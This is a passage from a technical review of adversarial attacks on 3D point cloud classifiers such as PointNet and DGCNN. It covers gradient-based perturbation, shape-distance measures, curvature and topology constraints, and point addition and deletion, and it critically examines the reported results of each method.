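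If n<sub>i</sub> is the direction of the point's gradient, multiplying it by the weight gives the gradient itself, scaled by one number for the whole cloud. This is the whole-cloud rule of Liu and colleagues with a different scale. The rule seems to cause less trouble here because the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. A hard limit also keeps every coordinate within 0.16 of its original value. The rule still causes some trouble, though. When Chen and colleagues tested the weights on DGCNN, the overall perturbation shrank a great deal, but the Hausdorff distance, which depends on the worst outlier, rose slightly.

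#### Adapting the step size

WAAttack also adjusts η for each object as it goes. After a trial step, it divides the fall in the loss by the loss at the start of the attack and compares the result with a threshold of 0.04:

- If the fall is greater than 0.04, the step size stays the same.
- If the fall is positive but no greater than 0.04, the step size grows by a factor of 1.6.
- If the loss has not fallen, the step size shrinks by a factor of 0.8.

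Suppose the correct class leads by 5 at the start. A step that cuts the lead to 4.7 makes progress of 0.3/5 = 0.06, so η stays at 0.007. If the next step cuts the lead only to 4.6, the progress is 0.02 and η rises to 0.0112. If the lead then grows, η falls to about 0.009. Steady progress at the threshold would remove the whole lead in 25 steps, half of the 50 allowed. Auto-PGD, the image attack with an adaptive step, instead starts with very long steps and only shortens them.

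#### Choosing which points to move

The second attack, SubAttack, adds a choice of points. It splits the cloud at random into four subsets of 256 points, which can combine in 15 ways. At each iteration it tries one step on every combination and gives it the score

S = (fall in loss) − 0.1 · D

where D is a weighted sum of the Chamfer distance, the Hausdorff distance and the L2 norm. Only the points in the best combination then move. The subsets are random, so they don't correspond to parts of the object such as a wing or a leg. A random split nevertheless worked better than a fixed one based on hashing.

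More subsets allow a finer choice, but each added subset roughly doubles the number of combinations. On DGCNN, going from four subsets to eight reduced the L2 norm from 0.267 to 0.237 and raised the time per object from 2.0 to 13.8 seconds.

#### Comparison with earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues compared both methods with eight earlier attacks, four of which are in the table. 3D-Adv is the point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues, GeoA³ adds a penalty for changes in local geometry, SI-Adv moves points in directions that preserve the shape, and CIM is designed to preserve curvature. All the figures are for untargeted attacks on ModelNet40.

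| Attack | PointNet: success | L2 norm | Seconds | DGCNN: success | L2 norm | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 100.0% | 0.768 | 93.6 | 100.0% | 1.388 | 74.7 |
| GeoA³ | 100.0% | 1.359 | 97.2 | 100.0% | 2.198 | 83.7 |
| SI-Adv | 100.0% | 0.561 | 0.99 | 100.0% | 1.096 | 0.75 |
| CIM | 99.9% | 0.560 | 1.36 | 99.7% | 1.093 | 1.19 |
| WAAttack | 100.0% | 0.181 | 0.26 | 99.7% | 0.332 | 0.18 |
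| SubAttack | 100.0% | 0.163 | 0.98 | 100.0% | 0.296 | 0.98 |

SubAttack's perturbations are less than a third as long as the shortest from earlier attacks on both networks, and WAAttack is the fastest attack in the table. Most of the improvement comes from WAAttack. Choosing subsets shortens the perturbation by only another 10% or so and takes about four to five times as long. GeoA³ still had a smaller Hausdorff distance on PointNet (0.0056 against SubAttack's 0.0072), which means its worst outlier was closer to the object.

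The lead over 3D-Adv may be smaller than these results suggest. Xiang and colleagues reported an average norm of 0.303 for their own targeted attack, but here the untargeted version, which is easier, has a norm of 0.768. The networks and the scaling of the objects differ between the two papers, but a gap this large suggests that the comparison doesn't show the older attack at its best. The SubAttack figures also vary within the paper. With four subsets on DGCNN, the norm is 0.296 in the main comparison and 0.267 in the test of different subset numbers.

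The method also works on ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned indoor objects with missing parts and background clutter. SubAttack succeeded on 99.5% of the clouds for PointNet and on all of them for DGCNN, where its average norm was only 0.137. Chen and colleagues suggest that the noise already present in the scans helps hide the moved points.

Later papers on white-box attacks still report success rates at or near 100%, and compete on how well their attacks hide the change. For example, *Topo-ADV* (2026) uses a differentiable measure of a shape's topology, such as its connected pieces and holes, to alter these features with gradients. It reaches success rates of up to 100% on PointNet and DGCNN, and its main claim is that the altered clouds look geometrically the same as the originals.

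## Measuring and limiting the change to a shape

Researchers need a measure of change to compare how well attacks hide their changes. The norms from image research work poorly for point clouds because they require two lists of equal length with the points in the same order. For example, if a cloud consists of the points (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), listing them in the opposite order and subtracting the two lists gives an L2 distance of √2 ≈ 1.41, although the shape is identical.

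Even when the points are correctly paired, the L2 norm does not depend on the direction of movement. If the points on a flat tabletop are 0.04 apart, moving one of them by 0.03 gives a norm of 0.03 whether it slides towards its neighbour, which leaves the table flat, or rises and sticks out.

### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances can be computed without pairing the points in advance. For each point in one cloud, both use the distance to the nearest point in the other. The Chamfer distance is the average of these distances, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest. Neither depends on the order of the points, and the clouds can have different numbers of points. On the tabletop, the sliding point ends up 0.01 from its neighbour's position, while the raised point is 0.03 from the nearest original point, so both measures are larger for the raised point.

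Papers differ in the details. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, square the distances. For an original cloud P with n points and an altered cloud P′ with n′ points, they use

Chamfer = (1/n′) Σ<sub>p′</sub> min<sub>p</sub> ‖p′ − p‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + (1/n) Σ<sub>p</sub> min<sub>p′</sub> ‖p − p′‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>

Hausdorff = max<sub>p′</sub> min<sub>p</sub> ‖p′ − p‖<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>

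Their Chamfer distance searches in both directions, but their Hausdorff distance searches only from the altered cloud to the original, so it can miss the loss of part of a shape. Suppose an attacker moves every point on a mug's handle exactly onto a point on the body. Every altered point then coincides with an original one, so the Hausdorff distance is zero even though the handle is gone. Searching from the original cloud to the altered one would detect the missing handle.

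The two measures can also rank attacks in opposite orders. For example, attacks might move 1,024 well-spaced points on a rounded object straight out from the surface, so that the original point nearest to each moved point is its own starting position. The table uses squared distances from the altered cloud to the original.

| Attack | Hausdorff | Chamfer, one direction |
|---|---|---|
| One point moves 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00024 |
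| Every point moves 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The Hausdorff distance is 100 times larger for the single outlier than for the slight swelling of the whole object. The Chamfer distance is about 10 times larger for the swelling, because it averages the outlier's displacement over 1,024 points.

Squaring can also change the ranking. If 11 points, rather than one, move by 0.5, the squared Chamfer distance is 0.0027, slightly more than for the swollen object. Without squaring, it is 0.0054 for the outliers and 0.05 for the swelling, so the swelling again has the larger distance. Chamfer distances from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers state their formulas. *Topo-ADV*, for example, uses the unsquared form.

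The same reversal appears with real attacks. Chen and colleagues compared attacks on PointNet using ModelNet40. The geometry-aware attack GeoA³ had a Chamfer distance of 0.00066 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.0056, while SI-Adv, which moves points along the surface, had distances of 0.00037 and 0.0257. SI-Adv's points are therefore closer to the original object on average, but its worst outlier is farther away.

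### Keeping points close to their neighbours

An outlier is far from the points around it, so an attack can add a penalty on the distance from each altered point to its k nearest neighbours. In its simplest form, the term is

L<sub>near</sub> = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1/k) Σ<sub>j near i</sub> ‖p′<sub>i</sub> − p′<sub>j</sub>‖<sub>2</sub>

Wen and colleagues describe an attack by Tsai and colleagues that combines the Carlini and Wagner framework with the Chamfer distance and a penalty on points that are far, on average, from their neighbours. If neighbouring points are 0.04 apart and one of them rises by 0.30, its average distance to its neighbours increases to about 0.30, so the penalty is high.

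Small bumps are penalised much less. If the attacker raises every other point on the tabletop by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01, in a chessboard pattern, each point ends up 0.02 above or below its four closest neighbours. Its distance to them rises only from 0.04 to 0.045. This may explain why Wen and colleagues found the surfaces from this attack rugged and easy to recognise as altered.

### Preserving local curvature

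GeoA³, the attack that Wen and colleagues introduced, penalises this kind of roughness directly. For each point p, it compares the directions to its 16 nearest neighbours with the normal n<sub>p</sub>, a unit vector at right angles to the surface:

κ(p) = (1/k) Σ<sub>q near p</sub> |(q − p) · n<sub>p</sub>| / ‖q − p‖<sub>2</sub>

On a flat surface, the direction to every neighbour is at right angles to the normal, so κ is 0. On the chessboard pattern, κ is 0.02/0.045 ≈ 0.45 if only the four closest neighbours are counted. The pattern therefore has a large effect on κ, although it raised the neighbour distance by only 12%.

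The curvature term is the average squared difference between κ at each altered point and κ at the nearest original point. A sharp corner can stay sharp without a penalty, but a flat area has to stay flat. GeoA³ minimises

L<sub>target</sub> + β · (Chamfer + 0.1 · Hausdorff + curvature term)

where L<sub>target</sub> is the cross-entropy loss for the chosen wrong class, and a binary search sets β. Unlike the Carlini and Wagner loss without a confidence margin, cross-entropy keeps raising the target's probability after the target class takes the lead.

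Wen and colleagues removed the terms one at a time to see which ones matter. They then deleted the 1% of points that lay unusually far from their neighbours and counted how many targeted attacks on PointNet still worked. Before the deletion, every attack in the table succeeded 100% of the time. They also measured roughness by averaging the distances of each point's neighbours from the local tangent plane and reporting the highest average in the cloud.

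| Attack | Success after deleting 1% of points | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues (L2 norm) | 1.42% | 0.177 |
| Tsai and colleagues (neighbour distance) | 23.84% | 0.160 |
| GeoA³ | 83.47% | 0.097 |
| GeoA³ without Chamfer | 82.17% | 0.102 |
| GeoA³ without Hausdorff | 24.51% | 0.159 |
| GeoA³ without curvature | 53.85% | 0.106 |

The Hausdorff term contributes most on both measures, and the Chamfer term makes little difference. Wen and colleagues explain that an attack without enough constraints tends to move a few points far, which the Hausdorff term penalises directly. The curvature term discourages outliers more gently and spreads the change over more points. GeoA³ leads on the roughness score partly because it minimises a closely related quantity.

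#### Changing the gradient instead of the loss

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Curvature-Invariant Adversarial Attacks for 3D Point Clouds*, object that κ averages over all neighbours and ignores the direction in which a point moves. On a cylinder, a point can slide along the axis without leaving the surface, but moving sideways in a straight line soon takes it off. A penalty term also adds weights to tune. Their attack, CIM, therefore edits each point's gradient instead of adding a loss term.

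The attack splits the gradient into a part along the normal and two parts in the tangent plane, one in the direction e<sub>1</sub> with the larger curvature λ<sub>1</sub> and one in the direction e<sub>2</sub> with the smaller curvature λ<sub>2</sub>. In the tangent plane, it keeps only the movement along e<sub>2</sub> if λ<sub>2</sub> is much smaller than λ<sub>1</sub>. If the two curvatures are similar, it keeps the movement along a mixture of e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> that favours e<sub>2</sub>. For example, curvatures of 4 and 3 give the direction 0.6e<sub>1</sub> + 0.8e<sub>2</sub>. Along the normal, the attack keeps only gradients with a negative sign.

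CIM's method for estimating the curvatures is flawed. It builds a covariance matrix from the differences between a point and its neighbours and treats the matrix's two largest eigenvalues as λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, but these eigenvalues measure how widely the neighbours spread in each direction, not curvature. On an evenly sampled cylinder, the neighbours spread slightly more along the axis, so the method would label the straight direction as the more curved one.

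Zhang and colleagues report average improvements of 7.2% in Hausdorff distance and 14.5% in a measure based on Gaussian curvature, the product of the two principal curvatures. Chen and colleagues later found that on ModelNet40, CIM's Hausdorff distance was slightly lower than SI-Adv's on PointNet (0.0251 against 0.0257) but higher on DGCNN (0.0221 against 0.0196). CIM's advantage over just keeping points on the surface seems small.

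### Moving along the surface

*Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced SI-Adv, which restricts each point's movement to its tangent plane. The surface projection of Liu and colleagues needed the original mesh, but SI-Adv estimates the plane from nearby points. It uses the same covariance matrix as CIM, which is suitable here because the direction in which the neighbours spread least is a good estimate of the normal.

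The attack then rotates the coordinate system at each point so that two axes lie in the plane and the third follows the normal, and sets the gradient along the third axis to zero. This gives the same result as subtracting the normal part from the gradient:

g<sub>tangent</sub> = g − (g · n) n

SI-Adv uses the Carlini and Wagner loss with no distance penalty. It takes 50 steps of size 0.007, re-estimates the planes after each step, and limits the change in each coordinate to 0.16.

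Huang and colleagues report that their attack, SI-Adv, had a success rate of 99.8% on PointNet, with a Chamfer distance of 0.00022 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.0204. An ordinary iterative gradient attack succeeded every time, but its distances were larger, at 0.00070 and 0.0304. Xiang and colleagues' attack had distances closer to SI-Adv's, at 0.00033 and 0.0211, but took 4.9 seconds per object, compared with 1.3 for SI-Adv. The improvement was larger on DGCNN, where SI-Adv's Hausdorff distance was 0.0127, about half the 0.0246 of Xiang and colleagues' attack.

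A tangent plane touches a curved surface at only one point. If the surface has a radius of curvature R, a step of length t along the plane ends √(R² + t²) − R above the surface. For t = 0.05, that is about 0.001 on a sphere of radius 1, but about 0.02 on a table leg of radius 0.05. Near a sharp edge, a point's neighbours lie on two different faces, so the estimated normal may fit neither. Huang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest smaller steps and more iterations.

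Another disadvantage of moving points only along the surface is that the altered cloud is a new sampling of the same object, so sampling the object again could undo the attack. For objects meant for printing, Wen and colleagues therefore do the opposite and keep only the movement along the normal.

### Symmetry and rotation

Many objects are symmetric, and a dent in one wing of an aeroplane may stand out because the other wing has none. *SymAttack*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, takes symmetry into account for this reason. A simple loss for this constraint reflects the altered cloud in the object's plane of symmetry and penalises the Chamfer distance between the cloud and its reflection. The attacker can then make matching changes to both wings without increasing this loss. Chen and colleagues credit *SymAttack* with much more natural-looking results, but they did not include it in their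 measurements.

Rotation raises a different problem, because it can move every point without changing the shape. A rotation is an isometry, a transformation that preserves the distance between every pair of points. If R is the rotation matrix, each point moves from p to Rp, and RᵀR = I. The attacker chooses only three angles instead of 3,072 coordinates. To allow slight departures from an exact isometry, an attack can optimise a general matrix A and penalise the size of AᵀA − I.

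The usual measures greatly overstate the effect of a rotation. Turning an object by 10° moves a point that is 0.5 from the axis by 2 × 0.5 × sin 5° ≈ 0.087. If all 1,024 points were at that distance, the L2 norm would be 2.8, about nine times the average of 0.303 that Xiang and colleagues reported. Yet the turned object is still an ordinary chair, say, and a viewer who compared the two clouds might notice the rotation but would have no reason to suspect tampering.

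The survey by Naderi and Bajić cites a paper by Zhao and colleagues on attacks of this kind, *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*. A related attack called Eps-iso allows deformations that are only approximately isometric. In *Topo-ADV*'s experiments on ModelNet40, Eps-iso succeeded 97.2% of the time on PointNet and every time on DGCNN.

### Changing topological features

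The constraints so far are meant to preserve some property of the shape. *Topo-ADV* instead aims to change the pattern of connected pieces, loops and hollows in the cloud, while keeping the geometry close to the original.

A finite set of points has no holes in the ordinary sense, so the attack uses persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point. As the radius increases, the balls merge into larger pieces and form loops and hollows that later fill in. Persistent homology records the radius at which each feature appears and disappears. The difference between the two is the feature's lifetime.

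Suppose a shape has eight points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring points are 0.765 apart, so balls growing around them meet and form a loop at a radius of 0.383. The loop fills in at a radius of 1, so its lifetime is 0.617. If the attacker widens one gap along the circle to 1.0, the loop doesn't close until the radius reaches 0.5, and its lifetime falls to 0.5. Lifetimes change smoothly with the positions of the points, so they have gradients that an attack can follow.

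*Topo-ADV* minimises

10 · L<sub>class</sub> + 0.001 · L<sub>topology</sub> + 5 · L<sub>geometry</sub>

- L<sub>class</sub> is an untargeted Carlini and Wagner loss.
- L<sub>topology</sub> includes the 50 longest lifetimes for each type of feature. The attack shortens them at first and later lengthens them. A second part compares the topology of the two clouds after a small network has turned each one's features into a vector.
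- L<sub>geometry</sub> combines the Chamfer distance with penalties for changes in the normals and the curvature, and for points that move differently from their neighbours.

The term that compares the two vectors seems to have the wrong sign. The stated aim is to make the topology different, but the formula adds the squared distance between the vectors to a loss that the attack minimises, which would keep the topology similar.

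After each of up to 300 steps, the attack removes any movement along the original normal and limits the total movement of each point to 0.55. This limit is generous, since on a sphere of radius 1, a point that moves 0.55 along its original tangent plane ends up 0.14 above the surface.

#### What the topology adds

On ModelNet40, the attack succeeded on 99.86% of objects for PointNet and on all of them for DGCNN, but the topological loss doesn't seem to be the reason. On PointNet, the success rate was 99.19% with the classification loss alone and 99.09% with the topological loss added. The ablation doesn't test the geometric loss without the topological one. It also includes only success rates, so it doesn't show whether the topological loss makes the changes harder to see.

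The evidence that the changes are hard to see is mixed. *Topo-ADV* compares its attack with ten others using a score for how evenly the points are spaced, where lower is better. On PointNet, its attack scores 0.012, while the others score between 0.288 and 0.381. The gap is suspiciously large, because the attack of Xiang and colleagues hardly moves most of the points and should leave their spacing almost unchanged, yet it scores 0.297. The papers may have computed the score differently.

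Another score compares how much the curvature varies across each cloud. On PointNet, *Topo-ADV* has the third-lowest value of the eleven attacks, but on DGCNN it has the second-highest. In a separate comparison with an attack called CFG, *Topo-ADV* has a much lower Chamfer distance (0.0024 against 0.32) and a lower Hausdorff distance (0.23 against 0.36), but its L2 norm is more than twice as large (0.54 against 0.22). If the Hausdorff distance is unsquared, at least one point is still almost a quarter of a unit from the original cloud.

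The largest topological change is in the hollows. The attack lowers the entropy of their lifetimes, a measure of how evenly the total lifetime is shared among them, by about 1.49 on average. The corresponding changes for connected pieces and loops are 0.06 and −0.03. *Topo-ADV* does not report these figures for other attacks. Almost any movement of the points alters some lifetimes, so it isn't clear how much of the change is specific to this method.

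### Do people notice the changes?

On images, a small norm is a reasonable proxy for invisibility because texture and shading hide faint noise. Wen and colleagues point out that a point cloud has no texture or shading. People judge its shape mainly by depth and outline, so a few points sticking out can spoil a smooth contour. Wen and colleagues support this with research on how people perceive shape and a finding that gallery visitors prefer gentle curves to sharp points. The gallery finding is weak support, since liking a shape less is different from noticing that it has changed.

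They also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants saw a picture of an original cloud with two altered versions, one from GeoA³ and one from the attack of Xiang and colleagues, and chose the version that looked more like the original. The order was random, and nobody could contribute more than 30 trials. In 1,500 trials with 128 people, participants chose the GeoA³ version 82.06% of the time.

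This is good evidence that GeoA³ looks closer to the original than the older attack does. But participants had to choose one of the two versions, so they could have noticed the changes in both. To test whether GeoA³ is imperceptible, the researchers would have to show people a single cloud, altered or not, and ask which it was. If nobody could tell, about half of the answers would be right. Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could read altered digits, which is a different question because a digit can be obviously damaged and still readable.

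Huang et al. and Chen et al. rely on distances and on pictures for readers to judge. *Topo-ADV* does the same, using its own scores. It argues that evenly spaced points make a cloud look plausible because people are sensitive to irregular density, but it does not test this with a user study.

An attack can score well on a measure and still visibly deform the shape. HiT-Adv, which deforms parts of the shape where people should be less likely to notice, has by far the best curvature score in the *Topo-ADV* comparison, on both PointNet and DGCNN. But Chen and colleagues looked at its results and judged the deformations visible. In their measurements on PointNet, it also has the largest Chamfer distance of the ten attacks.

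Researchers also disagree about where a change is easiest to hide. In *EIA*, Wang, Peng and colleagues assume that people tolerate changes better at edges than on flat areas. Huang and colleagues say their own attack looks worst at edges and corners, although this is partly because a tangent plane fits badly there. The assumption in *EIA* is also hard to reconcile with the argument that people recognise a point cloud mainly by its outline, because an object's edges often form part of that outline. Testing how well people detect changes of the same size at edges and on flat areas could settle the question.

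## Adding and removing points

An attacker can also change how many points a cloud has. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) sorts attacks into those that add, delete or perturb points, and notes that perturbation has had the most attention. Adding and deleting have no direct counterpart on images. A classifier built for 224 × 224 pixels cannot take an extra pixel, and an attacker who tries to delete one can only change its colour, which leaves it in the input. PointNet, by contrast, can take 900 or 1,100 points instead of 1,024.

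In basic PointNet, adding points can only raise the pooled features and deleting points can only lower them, whereas moving a point can do either. For example, if a cloud's pooled features are (0.9, 0.7) and the attacker adds a point with features (0.3, 0.8), the pooled features become (0.9, 0.8). No added point can lower the 0.9, because the original point that supplies it is still there.

Adding or removing a point is an all-or-nothing change, which makes gradient-based attacks harder. A new point has no coordinates to differentiate with respect to until it is placed, and an existing point can't be partly deleted. Trying every option is infeasible, since there are more than 10<sup>41</sup> ways to delete 20 points from 1,024. Attackers instead place a new point and then move it along the gradient, or use gradients to estimate the effect of each deletion.

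### Adding scattered points

Xiang and colleagues call their method initialise-and-shift. The attacker copies some of the cloud's points in place and then moves only the copies. The loss is the Carlini and Wagner loss from their point-shifting attack plus a distance penalty. Because the altered cloud has more points than the original, the penalty is either the squared Hausdorff or the squared Chamfer distance, measured from the altered cloud to the original. Copies that hardly move do not change the shape, and the attacker can discard them at the end.

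The copies start on critical points, the ones that supply PointNet's maxima. A copy of a critical point ties with its original, so even a small shift can raise a pooled feature. A copy of any other point might have to travel some way before it affected the output. (Xiang and colleagues write of the critical points "of the target". For scattered points this presumably means the object under attack, since a copy that stays put counts as not added.)

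They used the same 2,250 pairs of object and target class as before, and the attack reached the target every time with either distance. The two distances gave rather different clouds:

| Penalty | Success rate | Points added, on average | Largest distance from the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff | 100% | 88 | 0.18 |
| Chamfer | 100% | 51 | 0.42 |

Once one point has moved 0.1, the others can move just as far without increasing the Hausdorff penalty. A few distant outliers add little to the Chamfer penalty. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining the two penalties.

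### Adding clusters and small objects

A cloud of stray points looks like noise. Xiang and colleagues also tried adding one to three compact shapes, which a person might take for separate objects nearby. This is harder, because the new points have to stay together and easily get stuck near where they start. The starting positions therefore come from objects of the target class:

1. Pick eight random objects of the target class and take the 32 most important critical points of each, ranked by how many channels they supply. This gives 256 points.
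2. Run DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and discards isolated ones.
3. Keep the largest one, two or three groups and bring each to 32 points by sampling or padding.
4. Optimise the positions of these points.

If the target is an aeroplane, for instance, a dense group of critical points might lie where the tail usually is, and adding points there pushes the features towards those of an aeroplane. Using a single target object would give too few places to choose from, while using too many objects would scatter the critical points until no clear groups remained.

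In the last step the attacker minimises

L<sub>target</sub> + λ · Σ<sub>i</sub> ( D<sub>far</sub>(S<sub>i</sub>) + 0.1 · Chamfer(S<sub>0</sub>, S<sub>i</sub>) )

where S<sub>0</sub> is the original object, S<sub>i</sub> is the i-th cluster and D<sub>far</sub> is the largest distance between two points of the cluster. The D<sub>far</sub> term keeps each cluster small and the Chamfer term draws it towards the object's surface.

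To add small objects, the attacker shrinks an aeroplane to three-tenths of its size, samples 64 points from it and centres a copy on each group. The optimisation then penalises changes to the shape of the aeroplane rather than the width of a cluster. Xiang and colleagues imagined an adversary flying several tiny drones around the victim object.

The table gives the targeted success rates. The worst case is the pair of original and target class with the lowest rate.

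| Shapes added | Clusters, average | Clusters, worst case | Small objects, average | Small objects, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 64.0% | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 80.0% | 97.3% | 56.0% |

Success rates vary widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Each pair of classes has 25 test objects, so a rate of 4.0% means that a single cluster worked on one of them. The abstract's claim of more than 99% success "for all targeted attacks" holds for scattered points and three clusters, but not for the small objects.

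With more clusters, each one can also be smaller. A single cluster was 0.54 wide on average, which is conspicuous beside an object that fits in a sphere of radius 1. With three clusters, the average width fell to 0.18. The claim that these shapes look unsuspicious is based on pictures in which the additions are plainly visible. Xiang and colleagues admit that how an attacker would put scattered points into a real scene is an open question.

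### Why the starting position matters

Zhang and colleagues call their untargeted version point attachment. The new points start at random positions and move along the normalised gradient that lowers the correct class's output, with a small Chamfer penalty to keep them near the surface. The attack reduced PointNet's accuracy modestly, from 89.20% to 83.89% with 32 new points, and to 75.12% with 100 new points under a very loose distance limit.

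The random start is a likely reason. A new point that supplies no maximum has a classification gradient of zero, like any other non-critical point. Only the distance penalty then moves it, pulling it towards the object, where it is even less likely to become critical.

The variable step-size attack in *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (Arya, Naderi and Kasaei, 2021) starts by placing new points on the existing points with the largest gradients. At each step, it moves the new points along their gradients, or in a random direction if the gradient is zero. If a point ends up farther than ε from the nearest original point, the attack moves it back to distance ε. The steps start long, so that the points can cover more of the surface, and gradually get shorter.

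They compared this with point attachment on ModelNet40 under the same hard limits. Neighbouring points in the original clouds are about 0.05 apart, so even the looser limit of 0.1 keeps new points close to the surface.

| Network | Attachment: 25 points, ε = 0.05 | Variable step: 25 points, ε = 0.05 | Attachment: 100 points, ε = 0.1 | Variable step: 100 points, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 2.5% | 36.5% | 36.9% | 99.5% |
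| PointNet++ | 3.2% | 21.0% | 22.6% | 97.0% |
| DGCNN | 3.4% | 12.6% | 15.2% | 60.0% |

With 100 points and ε = 0.05, point attachment fooled PointNet 11.3% of the time, and shrinking its steps raised this only to 12.8%. The new attack reached 67.0% with a fixed step size and 77.6% with a shrinking one. Although the attack is named for its changing step size, most of the gain must therefore come from its other changes, such as the starting positions and the way it enforces the limit.

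Arya and colleagues also noticed that successful points spread out, because points close together overshadow each other. Max pooling would produce this effect, since only the higher of two similar features counts in each channel.

*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) describes an attack that needs no access to the classifier's internals, including its gradients. The attack creates the added points with a diffusion model, a network that generates shapes by gradually removing noise. The paper reports success rates of up to about 90%.

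### Deleting critical points one at a time

Xiang and colleagues did not allow deletion, because they wanted the points to keep covering the object. Zhang and colleagues consider deletion more realistic than moving every point, since real scanners often lose points when something blocks the view. Their budget is the number of deleted points. A Chamfer distance measured from the altered cloud to the original would always be zero, because every remaining point is also in the original.

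Their method, point detachment, relies on the structure of PointNet. If a point supplies the maximum in some channel and the attacker deletes it, the pooled value drops to the second-largest value in that channel. The size of the drop is therefore known in advance. Multiplying it by the gradient gives an estimate of how far the correct class's output p<sub>y</sub> will fall, and summing over channels gives the importance of point i:

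I<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> ∂p<sub>y</sub>/∂h<sub>ij</sub> · (largest value in channel j − second-largest value in channel j)

Here h<sub>ij</sub> is the feature of point i in channel j. The gradient is zero unless point i supplies the maximum, so only critical points can have importance. For basic PointNet the drops are exact, and the only approximation is treating the rest of the network as linear.

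Suppose a cloud has four points and two channels, and p<sub>y</sub> rises by 1.0 per unit of the first pooled feature and 0.8 per unit of the second. For simplicity, these rates are constant.

| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Importance at the start | Importance after deleting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 | – |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 |
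| D | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The output is more sensitive to the first channel, but if A were deleted, D would supply nearly the same value there, so A matters less than B. The attacker deletes B and recomputes the importance of the remaining points. C now supplies the second channel, and the next value there is only 0.20, so C, which had no importance before, is now the most important point. Deleting B and then C lowers p<sub>y</sub> by 0.40. Without recomputing, the attacker would have deleted B and A, which would have lowered p<sub>y</sub> by only 0.13.

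On ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per cloud, the accuracy of PointNet fell as follows:

| Points deleted | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.20% | 87.54% | 86.53% | 83.89% | 78.89% | 69.32% | 67.58% |

When Zhang and colleagues deleted the same numbers of points at random, PointNet stayed robust. But the second hundred chosen deletions also had very little effect, possibly because the method measures the effect of only one deletion at a time. If two points have nearly the same features, each seems unimportant because the other would replace it, even when deleting both would change the label.

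### Saliency maps

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, look for a score that works on any differentiable point cloud network. They define a point's contribution as the loss without the point minus the loss with it. Computing this directly would take a separate run of the network for every point, and many more for combinations of points, so they replace deletion with a differentiable movement of the point to the centre of the cloud.

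They reason that the outer points describe an object's shape, while a point at the centre carries almost no information about it, because the centre is at the same place in every cloud once the clouds have been aligned. To test this, they made two versions of each of thousands of clouds, one with 100 points deleted and one with the same 100 points moved to the centre. PointNet gave both versions the same label more than 95% of the time, whether the points were chosen at random, by distance or by saliency. The result for saliency is the most informative, since removing 100 random points rarely changes the label anyway.

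For a point at distance r from the centre, the score is

s = −(∂L/∂r) · r<sup>1+α</sup>

where L is the loss for the correct class, α is a constant that they set to 1, and the centre is the median of the coordinates along each axis, which a few outliers barely affect. The derivative measures how the loss changes as the point moves outwards. If it is negative, moving the point inwards raises the loss, so the score is positive and the point helps the network.

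A point at distance 0.8 with a derivative of −0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, while a point at distance 0.4 with the same derivative scores 0.08. A linear estimate of the effect of moving a point to the centre would multiply the derivative by the distance r only once, so the second factor of r gives extra weight to points far from the centre.

The attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, recomputes the scores for the rest, and repeats. The published pseudocode swaps "highest" and "lowest". The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 after 200 of the 1,024 points have been deleted. For PointNet++ and DGCNN, the random column gives the range over runs with up to 200 deletions.

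| Network | Random deletion | Highest saliency first |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% |

With 600 points deleted, PointNet still scored above 80% if the choice was random and close to zero if it followed the saliency scores.

Zheng and colleagues also tried deleting critical points, which is possible only on PointNet. Their most effective version repeatedly removed the points that supplied the most channels, and it lowered accuracy to 58.1%. The saliency attack lowered accuracy much further, but Zhang and colleagues lowered it only to 67.58%, with a method that uses more information. The two groups trained their own networks, so the difference between their results may be weak evidence of which method is stronger.

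The saliency attack may do better because the points it removes tend to cluster, often making up a whole part of the object, such as the base of a lamp. This deletes the critical points together with the neighbours that would have replaced them.

This also makes some of the successes questionable. Zheng and colleagues report that people also identified several of the reduced clouds as other objects. If a lamp without its base looks like something else, the network's new label is hardly a mistake. The 44.3% therefore includes both true adversarial examples and shapes that now look like different objects, and there is no count of either.

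Deleting the points with the lowest scores instead raised PointNet's accuracy, to as much as 91.4%. Zheng and colleagues compare this to removing noise. This method can't be used to improve a classifier, though, because the scores depend on the correct label.

### Robust to chance, weak against choice

Qi and colleagues' theorem about critical points only partly explains why random deletion does so little harm. Clouds of 1,024 points have an average of 429 critical points, so deleting 200 points at random still removes about 84 critical ones.

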